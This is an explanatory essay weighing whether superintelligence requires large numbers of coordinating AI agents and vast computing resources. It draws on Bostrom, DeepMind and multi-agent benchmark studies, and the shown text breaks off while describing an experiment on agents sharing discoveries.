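# Does superintelligence require huge numbers of coordinating AI agents and vast resources?

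## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* traces the present debate back to the statistician Irving John Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine", a computer that could rewrite itself and improve each time. Most writers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human, as a step toward superintelligence. Some expect scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, to be enough to reach superintelligence.

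Good imagined one machine. Developers now also run AI models in groups that divide up a job, and a different view has developed around that practice. It holds that superintelligence can arise only from a very large number of AI agents working together on a very large amount of computing power. On this view, superintelligence is therefore less likely than people who expect it from further scaling think.

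The claim combines four assertions: that the agents must be many, that they must coordinate, that the resources must be large, and that all this makes superintelligence improbable. Any of them could be true while the others are false. A thousand copies of a model that never communicate are many agents without coordination. A single agent can use an enormous amount of computing power, while many small models can run on little. Concluding that superintelligence is improbable requires a further premise about supply, because a large requirement is an obstacle only if nobody is likely to meet it.

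### Agents, copies and computing work

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, set by training, and the code that uses them. A copy is one running instance of that file. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists exact copying among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence. A computer can duplicate the program's memory state along with the program, so a new copy starts with everything the original had learned. An operator can also pause a copy and resume it at will.

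An agent is one running copy of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, rather than answering one question and stopping. A swarm is many agents that work on one task at the same time and can exchange results.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. It is a unit of computing work, not of speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations a second. A job of 10^18 FLOP would have taken that machine almost eight days. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model, whether as one agent or as many.

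Suppose a family scans 3,000 old letters and asks an AI model to catalogue the date, writer and subject of each. One agent takes ten hours. A hundred agents, with thirty letters each, could finish in six minutes. The training compute is the same in both cases, because the developer trained the model once, before the family used it. The inference compute is nearly the same, because the model has to read 3,000 letters either way. The hundred agents use more chips at once, and the family gets the catalogue sooner.

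Then a letter in one agent's pile mentions "the business in Leeds", and the letter that explains it is in another agent's pile. A single agent with a good memory would connect the two. The hundred agents can do so only by passing notes, which is what coordination means here, and each note takes extra inference compute to write and read. The family could also have used far more resources on the single agent than on the hundred, by having it reread the whole collection fifty times or by choosing a much larger model. So a system with fewer agents can use more resources.

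"Large resources" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to physical computing or to effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations, and Genewein and colleagues treat such a gain as equivalent to owning more chips. If superintelligence requires a fixed amount of effective compute, it requires fewer chips and less electricity each time algorithms improve. Those requirements could fall faster under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research.

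One running copy of a reasoning model working on one task counts as one agent, even if its written reasoning contains different perspectives that argue with and correct each other. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls such a model a "society of thought", which may be a fair description of how it thinks. But if perspectives within a chain of reasoning counted as agents, every reasoning model would already be a group, and nobody could test whether superintelligence requires a group.

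### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it is strongest on tasks that can be divided and worked on in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

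Corporations show the difference between the forms because they have some of the collective kind of strength and neither of the others. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a company that can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could, but can't play great chess at one second per move, however many people it employs. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity from nothing, as Einstein did, though nobody can check this. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems that would vastly outperform any existing human group, so he does not apply it to existing companies.

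A reader's comment beneath the same AISafety.info article divides the collective form into many minds that run side by side without communicating and many minds with an organisation that assigns and combines their work. The commenter sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not match the speed or quality of a greater mind. The claim about swarms concerns the organised version, since it involves agents working together.

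*Superintelligence 5* observes that being collective seems less like a third way of being more intelligent than a means of being faster or doing better things. "Collective" describes how a system is put together, whereas speed and quality describe what it can achieve. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others. A collective of AI researchers, for instance, might design a single mind of superhuman quality. So "superintelligence must be collective" could mean that every superintelligence must be a group, or only that the first one must. If a collective superintelligence built a single superintelligent mind, that would refute the first claim but not the second.

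### Better than whom?

Bostrom's best-known definition, quoted in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), describes superintelligence as an intellect far above the "cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. "Humans" could mean one expert at a time, a large organisation of experts, or humanity together, and the need for many coordinating agents seems quite different in each case.

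The expert bar is the oldest of these definitions and still the usual one in journalism. In 1998 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open how it would be built, so it could be one computer or an ensemble of networked computers. He excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under this definition, being a group doesn't help a system qualify, and a group that does poorly in many fields may not qualify however much it produces.

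Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the level of organisations, requiring a superintelligence to beat large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. The AI system must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The technology is limited to 2010 because experts with newer tools might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, which would make the standard circular.

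Under this definition, a system must surpass in one year what ten thousand experts could do in ten, which is 100,000 years of expert work. Groups lose effort to meetings and duplication, so the real equivalent is smaller, but still far beyond one mind working at human speed. A system could close the gap by thinking thousands of times faster, by having insights that make most of the labour unnecessary, or by running a great many copies. Developers can already do the last of these, though the definition does not require it. Its authors say they set the bar high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, so whether it is one mind or a million depends partly on how one counts.

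Other formal definitions also require coordination. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI agent with teams of experts on families of tasks. For each family, it subtracts the experts' average score from the AI's and divides by the standard error of the difference. The AI passes if the result reaches a threshold such as 2. The top level, superintelligence, also requires near-perfect scores on measures of coordination, so a solitary system that beat every team on every task could still fail. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, plots competence against coordination. It calls AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "superintelligent" if it dominates the whole range of average capabilities, including coordination, that a human-only firm can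 attain. This is a milder test than out-producing a large firm because it compares averages and ignores headcount.

To meet the humanity bar, a system must achieve more than all people do together. Bostrom's 2014 standard for a collective superintelligence is close to this, since it requires vastly outperforming any present cognitive system, and humanity as a whole is arguably the largest of those. Genewein and colleagues consider a related standard, "human obsolescence", which a system meets when it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. They judge this standard to be higher than their own bar, perhaps much higher, and do not adopt it. A system measured against eight billion people working in parallel must somehow make up for their numbers, so this bar, too, favors the answer that superintelligence requires a group, but it doesn't settle the question.

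Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that current AI qualifies as superintelligent because it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every subject at once, even if humans remain better at some things. By a definition this broad, superintelligence plainly does not need huge numbers of coordinating agents, and it makes no sense to ask how likely it is, because it would already exist.

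Vague boundaries can be harmless. Ord's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above. Hikers can plan for both, although nobody will be able to say exactly where the cloud begins. But two people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about whether superintelligence needs huge numbers of coordinating agents, because one compares it with a single expert and the other with a whole research field.

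### What "requires" can mean

"Requires" can have three meanings here. The strict sense is that superintelligence is impossible without many agents and large resources, by any method anyone could ever devise. The present-methods sense is that it is impossible without them using current kinds of models, chips and training. The first-route sense is that using many agents and large resources is only the most likely way to reach superintelligence first, and other ways exist.

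Powered flight shows how much these senses differ. In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane with a petrol piston engine of about twelve horsepower. Powered flight required a piston engine in the first-route sense, since that is how people first managed it. The present-methods sense is defensible too, because in 1903 nothing else offered enough power for its weight to carry a person under control. But powered flight did not require a piston engine in the strict sense. A jet aircraft flew in 1939, and in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel on less than half a horsepower. Although the Wrights' success was excellent evidence about the first route, it was not evidence that other routes were closed. The amount of power needed also fell once designers had lighter materials and better wings.

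Each sense needs different evidence. The strict sense needs an argument from physics, mathematics or the nature of intelligence, and a single counterexample would refute it. Experiments with today's models can support the present-methods sense, but only until the methods change. Budgets, engineering plans and trends are evidence about the likeliest first route. The sense also determines whether a shortage of resources would make superintelligence improbable. If the requirement is strict, superintelligence can be no more probable than the availability of the resources it needs. If large resources are only part of the likeliest first route, a shortage rules out that route but not the others.

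### Who asserts which part

Different people tend to make different parts of the claim. Evans and colleagues assert the part about many agents because they think intelligence is social by nature, and they foresee hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. They think a single all-powerful mind may never exist. But they also think an intelligence explosion involving many agents has in some sense begun, which is nearly the opposite of calling it improbable.

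Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of the large-resources part of the claim. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would "require" millions of chips, and he still thought 2026 or 2027 the most likely date. Being smarter than almost all humans is a lower bar than being smarter than the best expert. His "require" is also best read as meaning "require with present methods", because he says in the same essay that the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling rapidly.

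Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, is among those who have doubts about the pace of AI progress. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he points to the rapidly rising cost of improving results with more inference compute, and predicts "appreciable slowing" from 2027. According to the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still finds an explosion credible enough that he wants a moratorium on superintelligence now.

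## Whether a superintelligence must be a group

Evans and colleagues make the most direct argument that a superintelligence must be a group. They hold that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so "human scale" has no clear meaning for a single mind. They add that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. They think AI continues this pattern because developers train language models on the written record of human social life. They conclude that the next leap should be social too, and call the idea of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

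### What the history of intelligence supports

The premise about people is partly true. A child who grew up without language or teaching would probably not discover arithmetic. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. But someone who needs a group to learn may not need one to think. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, using mathematics that many other people had created. He did need help at the end, when a referee found a gap in the proof and Wiles closed it with his former student Richard Taylor. A language model acquires knowledge that other people produced during its training and keeps it afterward. So the premise shows that a group had to produce what a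 superintelligence knows, but not that the superintelligence has to be a group itself.

The premise about earlier leaps rests on a few cases, some of which fit badly. Evans and colleagues cite the idea that primate intelligence grew with social group size rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. This is the social brain hypothesis of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared species by the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. If he is right, life in bigger groups favoured animals with bigger brains, so the improvement was in individual brains. But *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017), which compared more than 140 species, found evidence against his hypothesis.

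Language is also a mixed case. It made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which each generation builds on the knowledge of the last. But chimpanzees also live in groups, and those that researchers raised among people and taught to sign did not acquire anything like human grammar, so something in individual brains had to change first. Writing, law and bureaucracy fit the argument best. Human brains have changed little in the five thousand years since the first Sumerian tablets, so most of what humanity has learned to do since then must have come from organisation, tools and accumulated knowledge.

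The field has made great progress by scaling up single models, which counts against the view that a superintelligence must be a group. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) don't dispute this progress, although they want developers to build teams of AI agents, as their title, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, suggests.

Cooperation was the only way for people to become much more capable within a few thousand years. A newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal, the adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and nobody can copy their memories into a colleague. Computers relax these limits. Genewein and colleagues expect that an AI system's working memory and processing speed, unlike a brain's, will keep growing with the hardware. Even if every past leap was social, the limits of human biology may be the reason, in which case the pattern gives little guidance about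 systems without those limits.

Evans and colleagues predict only that the next leap will be plural if AI follows the path of the earlier transitions. History is therefore a modest precedent for the first route, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence must be a group.

### Why many researchers expect a group anyway

Singer and Garzino Demo give a different argument for groups. They think deep intellectual breakthroughs should come from diverse teams of AI agents, for the same reasons that they usually come from diverse communities of scientists. One of their examples is the decades-long disagreement over whether stomach acid or a bacterial infection causes peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field settled on acid. A few people continued to pursue the infection hypothesis, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence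 that helped vindicate it. A lone researcher who accepted the 1954 result would reasonably have stopped looking. Groups also explore more hypotheses, and they can leave cautious work to some members and speculative work to others, whereas a single investigator has to be both cautious and bold.

They also rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's (2004) theorem that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be expected to beat a group of the best individual ones. The problem-solvers are like climbers looking for the highest peak in fog, each with a personal rule for where to step next. The best climbers tend to use similar rules, so they get stuck on the same lower peak. Climbers with varied rules get stuck in different places, and when one stops, another can continue from there. The theorem assumes that no climber reliably finds the highest peak alone. This is true of human scientists and probably of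 current AI models, but whether it would be true of a superintelligence is the point in dispute.

The theorem is also more about variety than the number of agents. Ten thousand copies of one model may all get stuck at the same local optimum, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far a group of near-identical models can become more than the sum of its members. A dozen models with different training might fit Singer and Garzino Demo's argument better than a huge number of copies. Their argument is about where to expect breakthroughs, and they do not claim to prove that a single superintelligent agent is impossible.

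Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest on economic grounds that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Sellers respond with specialised agents, and progress comes to depend on systems that route each task to the right agent. On this view, AGI would be a mature economy of agents rather than a particular machine. How soon it arrives depends on the cost of connecting agents to each other and to existing businesses. The network stays sparse if that cost stays high, but could become dense very quickly if common communication standards bring it close to zero.

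Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. None of them could produce the report alone, but only because each lacks the others' tools. One agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could do the whole job, so the example shows how a market might divide the work but not that dividing it is necessary.

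The premise that individual agents fall far short has also weakened. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, the organisation behind that measurement, put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Price explains why people would use many cheap agents for everyday work, but a company or government that badly wanted a superintelligence could pay for an uneconomical one.

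The idea of a distributed superintelligence is older than the patchwork hypothesis. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services, each limited to its own kind of task, than from one general agent. Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) describes a different kind of group, whose members are each generally intelligent, may start out as identical copies, and can change roles as people in an organisation do. Ngo reasons that anyone who trains one AGI will want to copy it to get more work done, and that copies that share what they learn will be more efficient than copies that don't. This reasoning assumes that somebody has already built one very capable mind. Ngo also compares the collective with a single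 AGI that can do as much intellectual work as all its members together, which makes sense only if such a system could exist.

The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues lists groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are further scaling, new kinds of algorithm and recursive self-improvement, and several routes could advance at once. The agents might form a fully automated company or coordinate through prices in a market that nobody directs. The report acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how new abilities emerge in such groups.

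It also describes when the group would matter most. Today's models learn mainly from human concepts, which may leave them unable to form new ones. Individual systems might then level off near human ability, while greater numbers and better organisation could still push the collective far beyond it. If that happens, superintelligence will require a group with present methods, at least until someone finds a training method that removes the barrier.

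An essay published in October 2026 by RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that a distributed superintelligence already exists. Its author reasons that as models and agents spread and coordinate, the whole ecosystem gains abilities that no single model has. But a toolbox can also do things that no tool in it can do, so this standard is far lower than outperforming a large organisation of experts. The millions of agents in use also work mostly on unrelated jobs for different people, so they are hardly a swarm. The author accepts that superintelligence may emerge from a single model as well, so the essay gives little support to the view that a superintelligence must be a group.

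### The case for a single mind

The opposing argument is that some abilities depend on what one mind can hold and connect, so adding members to a group cannot supply them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, has long pointed to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains share a general plan, and the human brain is about three times as large, but no number of cooperating chimpanzees would prove a theorem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends this comparison beyond humans with his idea of quality superintelligence. He suggests that there may be mental talents that no human has, and that a system could have them without more computing power than a brain.

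Ngo draws a different lesson from the same animals. He writes that the problem for chimpanzees was that millions of humans developed a culture, not that one human was clever enough to take over the world. Both accounts can be true, since culture needed brains that could sustain it, and one such brain without a culture would have achieved little. But Ngo also argues that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution has fitted the parts of one brain to each other. A group is more flexible, though, since people can change a team's rules far more easily than the workings of a brain. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that this advantage carries over to AI, because many of the things that make brains hard to modify do not apply to software.

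A 1999 chess game came close to a direct test of whether a group can outperform a strong individual. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong young players. The game was close for much of its length, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. Voting is a crude way to combine minds, and a better-organised group might have beaten him. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, later reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go as a single system. This shows that a system can far exceed human ability in a demanding field without being a group. But games have clear rules and a clear winner, so the result does not prove that one mind could be superhuman at everything.

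Companies are often cited as evidence that a superintelligence must be a group. The usual reply is that companies are not superintelligent in the relevant sense, since they excel only at work that can be divided into pieces. It is less clear how far that reply applies to groups of AI agents, because many of a company's weaknesses come from the way people communicate. A manager can read only so many reports a day, so large companies need layers of management, and each layer loses information. Employees also have aims of their own. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to avoid many of these problems, since they can exchange data very quickly and may all be copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who talks to every employee. An AI company could therefore be far more capable than a human company with the same headcount, so the failings of today's companies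 are weak evidence against a collective superintelligence. The success of companies is equally weak evidence that a superintelligence must be collective, because a company cannot enlarge one employee's brain instead of hiring more people.

The better the members of a group communicate, the more the group resembles a single mind. If ten thousand agents could each instantly access everything the others knew, it would be hard to say why they were ten thousand minds and not one.

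### Voices inside one model

The same difficulty arises in reverse when a single model behaves like a group. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on social intelligence, also took part in the experiments behind its phrase "society of thought". In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems, from logic puzzles to graduate-level science, to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same foundations. Another AI model then read the models' written reasoning and recorded where they asked and answered questions, changed viewpoint, or brought viewpoints into conflict or reconciled them.

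After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces contained questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than those of its ordinary counterpart, and changes of viewpoint about 21 points more often. Both were also more common on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly generated objections to its own proposals, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the published charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 distinct perspectives per problem and the ordinary models 1.4.

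None of this shows that the internal argument causes the better answers, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, conversational passages became more common and accuracy doubled on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that some other process inside the model could have produced both effects.

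Kim and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment. They prepared one version of a small model with worked examples written as dialogue and another with similar examples written as monologue. They then trained both versions, and an unprepared one, with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers. After 40 steps, the unprepared model solved 6% of the puzzles, the monologue version 28% and the dialogue version 38%. Monologue examples thus added 22 percentage points, and using dialogue instead added another ten. They used two small models, however, and in one of them the monologue version eventually caught up almost completely. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, which is more than experiments of this size can support. A safer reading is that disagreement among viewpoints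 helps a model reason, and that training for correct answers tends to produce such disagreement.

Counting these voices as agents would not support the claim that superintelligence requires huge numbers of agents, because there are only about three voices, and they share one set of weights and one running text. If three voices inside one model can supply some of the benefits of debate, the finding is evidence that a single agent can do part of what people thought required a group. Counting them as agents would also make the requirement trivial, since every reasoning model would already meet it.

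The commenter on Ngo's essay suggests telling two AIs from one by cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides keep pursuing goals. Agents on separate machines can pass this test, but it can't be applied to voices in one chain of reasoning because there is no cable between them to cut.

More formal work suggests that the number of agents can depend on the level of description. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent when an observer can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The paper applies this to a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims at a high prediction and the critic at an accurate one, so neither aims at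 the reward itself. But the pair behaves like one agent that maximises reward, and the one-agent description is a valid simplification of the two-agent one.

If the same system can correctly be described as one agent or as many, the claim that "superintelligence requires ten thousand agents" has no definite meaning without a definition of "agent". The most useful convention is to count each running copy of a model as one agent, because each copy has its own memory and has to exchange messages with the others.

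### One machine taking turns

The number of running copies is less fundamental than it looks, however, because one machine can run them in turn. Suppose a swarm of 10,000 agents works on a job for 88 hours, and the same job is then given to a single machine that can run only one agent at a time. The machine loads the first agent, lets it take one step, saves its memory and loads the next. Messages go into a shared folder, where each agent reads them when its turn comes. After the last agent's step, the machine returns to the first. If the job doesn't depend on an outside clock or a changing environment, every agent receives the same messages in the same order and can produce the same output as it did in the swarm. Since the agents are copies of one model, the machine stores the weights once, along with 10,000 separate memories.

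The single machine takes much longer than the swarm. The swarm does 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 hours of work, and a year has about 8,766 hours, so the single machine needs roughly 100 years, plus the time it spends switching between agents.

A single machine with enough time and storage can do in sequence anything that many agents do in parallel, so superintelligence does not strictly require many agents running at once, unless speed is part of its definition. But 10,000 agents cannot always do a century of sequential thought in 88 hours, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

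A lone agent might not need the full century. Suppose each member of the swarm tries a different approach to a problem, and exactly one approach works. A lone agent that tried them in random order would find the working approach after about 50 years on average, and sooner if it learned from its failures.

Part of the remaining argument is about deadlines. A century is too long for almost any purpose, including responding to a rival company or an epidemic. Some definitions, such as that of Genewein and colleagues, also include a time limit, so a swarm that met the standard could fail it if its agents had to take turns. To match the swarm's 88 hours, a single agent that normally wrote 100 words a second would have to run 10,000 times as fast, writing a million words a second. Present models write one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on those before it, which limits how far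 extra chips can speed up a single copy. Running more copies is an easier way to save time. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, likewise concludes that extra agents do more for speed than for intelligence.

The remaining argument for needing a group is about memory. One machine can run the whole swarm by having the agents take turns, but they still have 10,000 separate memories, which a single agent might not be able to replace. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which developers call its context window. Suppose the window holds a million words and every agent in the swarm fills its own. Together they hold ten billion words, and a single agent could hold only one ten-thousandth of that at a time. It would have to keep the rest in files and pick the right one to open.

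Tomašev and colleagues list limited context windows among the bottlenecks that a group can get around. A single agent can also get around them by writing notes, clearing its window and continuing from the notes. But each time, it loses whatever the notes left out, and an early mistake can carry into all the later notes with no other agent to catch it. A swarm has much the same problem, because none of its members can see all ten billion words and the messages they send each other are also summaries.

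One could describe the note-taking agent as a series of agents, each handing its work to the next. Evans and colleagues imagine a more elaborate version, in which an agent facing a hard problem starts copies of itself, divides the problem among them and merges the results. Such a system might grow from one agent to several hundred and shrink back to one within a day.

With current models, a task too large for one context window needs either many windows or many rounds of note-taking, and if the deadline is tight, many agents may have to work at once. These needs come from the limited memory and speed of today's systems. Larger windows, faster chips or models that keep learning as they work would each reduce the number of agents needed. Neither human history nor the theory of groups implies a minimum of more than one agent.

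## What a team of agents can do that one agent cannot

Experiments can test whether teams of agents do things that single agents can't. A team could reach the same result sooner, get a better result from the same total amount of computing, or reach a result that no single agent would reach, however much time and computing it had. Only the third would support the claim that superintelligence requires a team, because in the first two cases one agent could do the same work by taking longer or using more computing.

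### Why the budgets have to be equal

Suppose one agent solves a hard puzzle in 10% of its attempts, and a team of five solves it 40% of the time. The team's fourfold advantage comes entirely from making more attempts. If five agents worked without communicating, at least one would solve the puzzle about 41% of the time, because the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59%.

A fair test therefore gives both sides the same total budget. A team of five can be compared with five independent agents, of which only the best result counts, and with a single agent given five times the budget of each team member. Picking the best of five results requires a verifier, which is a reliable way to check, with few resources, whether an answer is right or how good it is. A team that beats the independent agents has gained something from communicating. It may still lose to the single agent, and a win there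 would show an advantage only at the budget tested.

Whether a team beats a single agent can also depend on which resource researchers hold equal. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found in a pilot that a single agent read 57 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for every token it wrote. Equalising total tokens would have penalised a team mainly for reading the same instructions several times, so they equalised the tokens written instead. Other researchers equalise hours, dollars or moves in a game.

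Many reported advantages of teams shrink or disappear under such tests. Yang and Shi describe work by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and teams the same allowance of reasoning tokens and found the single agent best or tied at every allowance except the smallest. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with three roles. The team's small lead over one agent was within the noise when both used the same amount of computing, and the team only tied when it used two to three times as much.

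### When dividing the work pays

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the broadest equal-budget comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, members work alone and the system combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, members debate as equals. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between members. Single agents and teams had the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt on average.

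The table compares the success rates of the best and worst kinds of team with the single agent's. The percentages are relative changes, so +81% on the financial tasks means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task set | What the agents do | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
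| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all six sets, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. But the financial tasks suited teams because they divide easily. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one at a time and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

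PlanCraft shows the opposite case. To craft a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, only the third agent did anything useful. The first was assigned to research the recipe, which takes a single step to look up, and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

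Messages also used up the token budget. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, centralised teams about 28 and hybrid teams about 44. Spread evenly, 4,800 tokens allow about 670 per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. A single agent also sees the whole history of the task, whereas each member of a team sees only its own part and the others' messages. Team members also duplicated some work, and Kim and colleagues put the overlap at 41% to 50%.

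Agents in a team can check each other's work. An agent may repeat its own mistake when it rereads its reasoning, but another agent may notice it. When a coordinator compared the members' work, agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for teams whose members worked independently with nobody comparing their work.

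Without such checks, errors can spread from one agent's work into the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. When measured by the number of failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb from their data that adding agents is no longer worthwhile once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination takes as much effort as before. The rule correctly predicted whether the best kind of team would help in 15 of 16 further combinations, though each included only 20 tasks.

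The exact threshold is much less certain, because it depends on an imprecise estimate. It is the estimated effect of adding agents, 0.040, divided by 0.236, the estimated rate at which that effect shrinks as single-agent performance rises. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Workbench is also an exception in the table, since the best teams gained slightly there even though a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The best teams gained 81% on Finance Agent but only 2% on Terminal-Bench, although the single-agent success rates were almost the same. How well a task can be divided seems to matter much more than how well one agent already does it.

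Yang and Shi identify another source of error in measuring a team's gain, which is its score minus the single agent's score. A lucky run by the single agent makes the gain look smaller, so gains can appear to shrink as single agents improve even if the true gains do not.

### When sharing discoveries pays

The agents in a team can all attempt the whole task and tell each other what they find, instead of dividing it into parts. Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft and UC Berkeley tested this arrangement in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). They gave identical agents a shared log and a record of scores, but no roles and no manager. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

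The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 8.0% of their games, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. A team wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but matching its score would take 33 independent agents, which would write almost five times as many tokens as the team.

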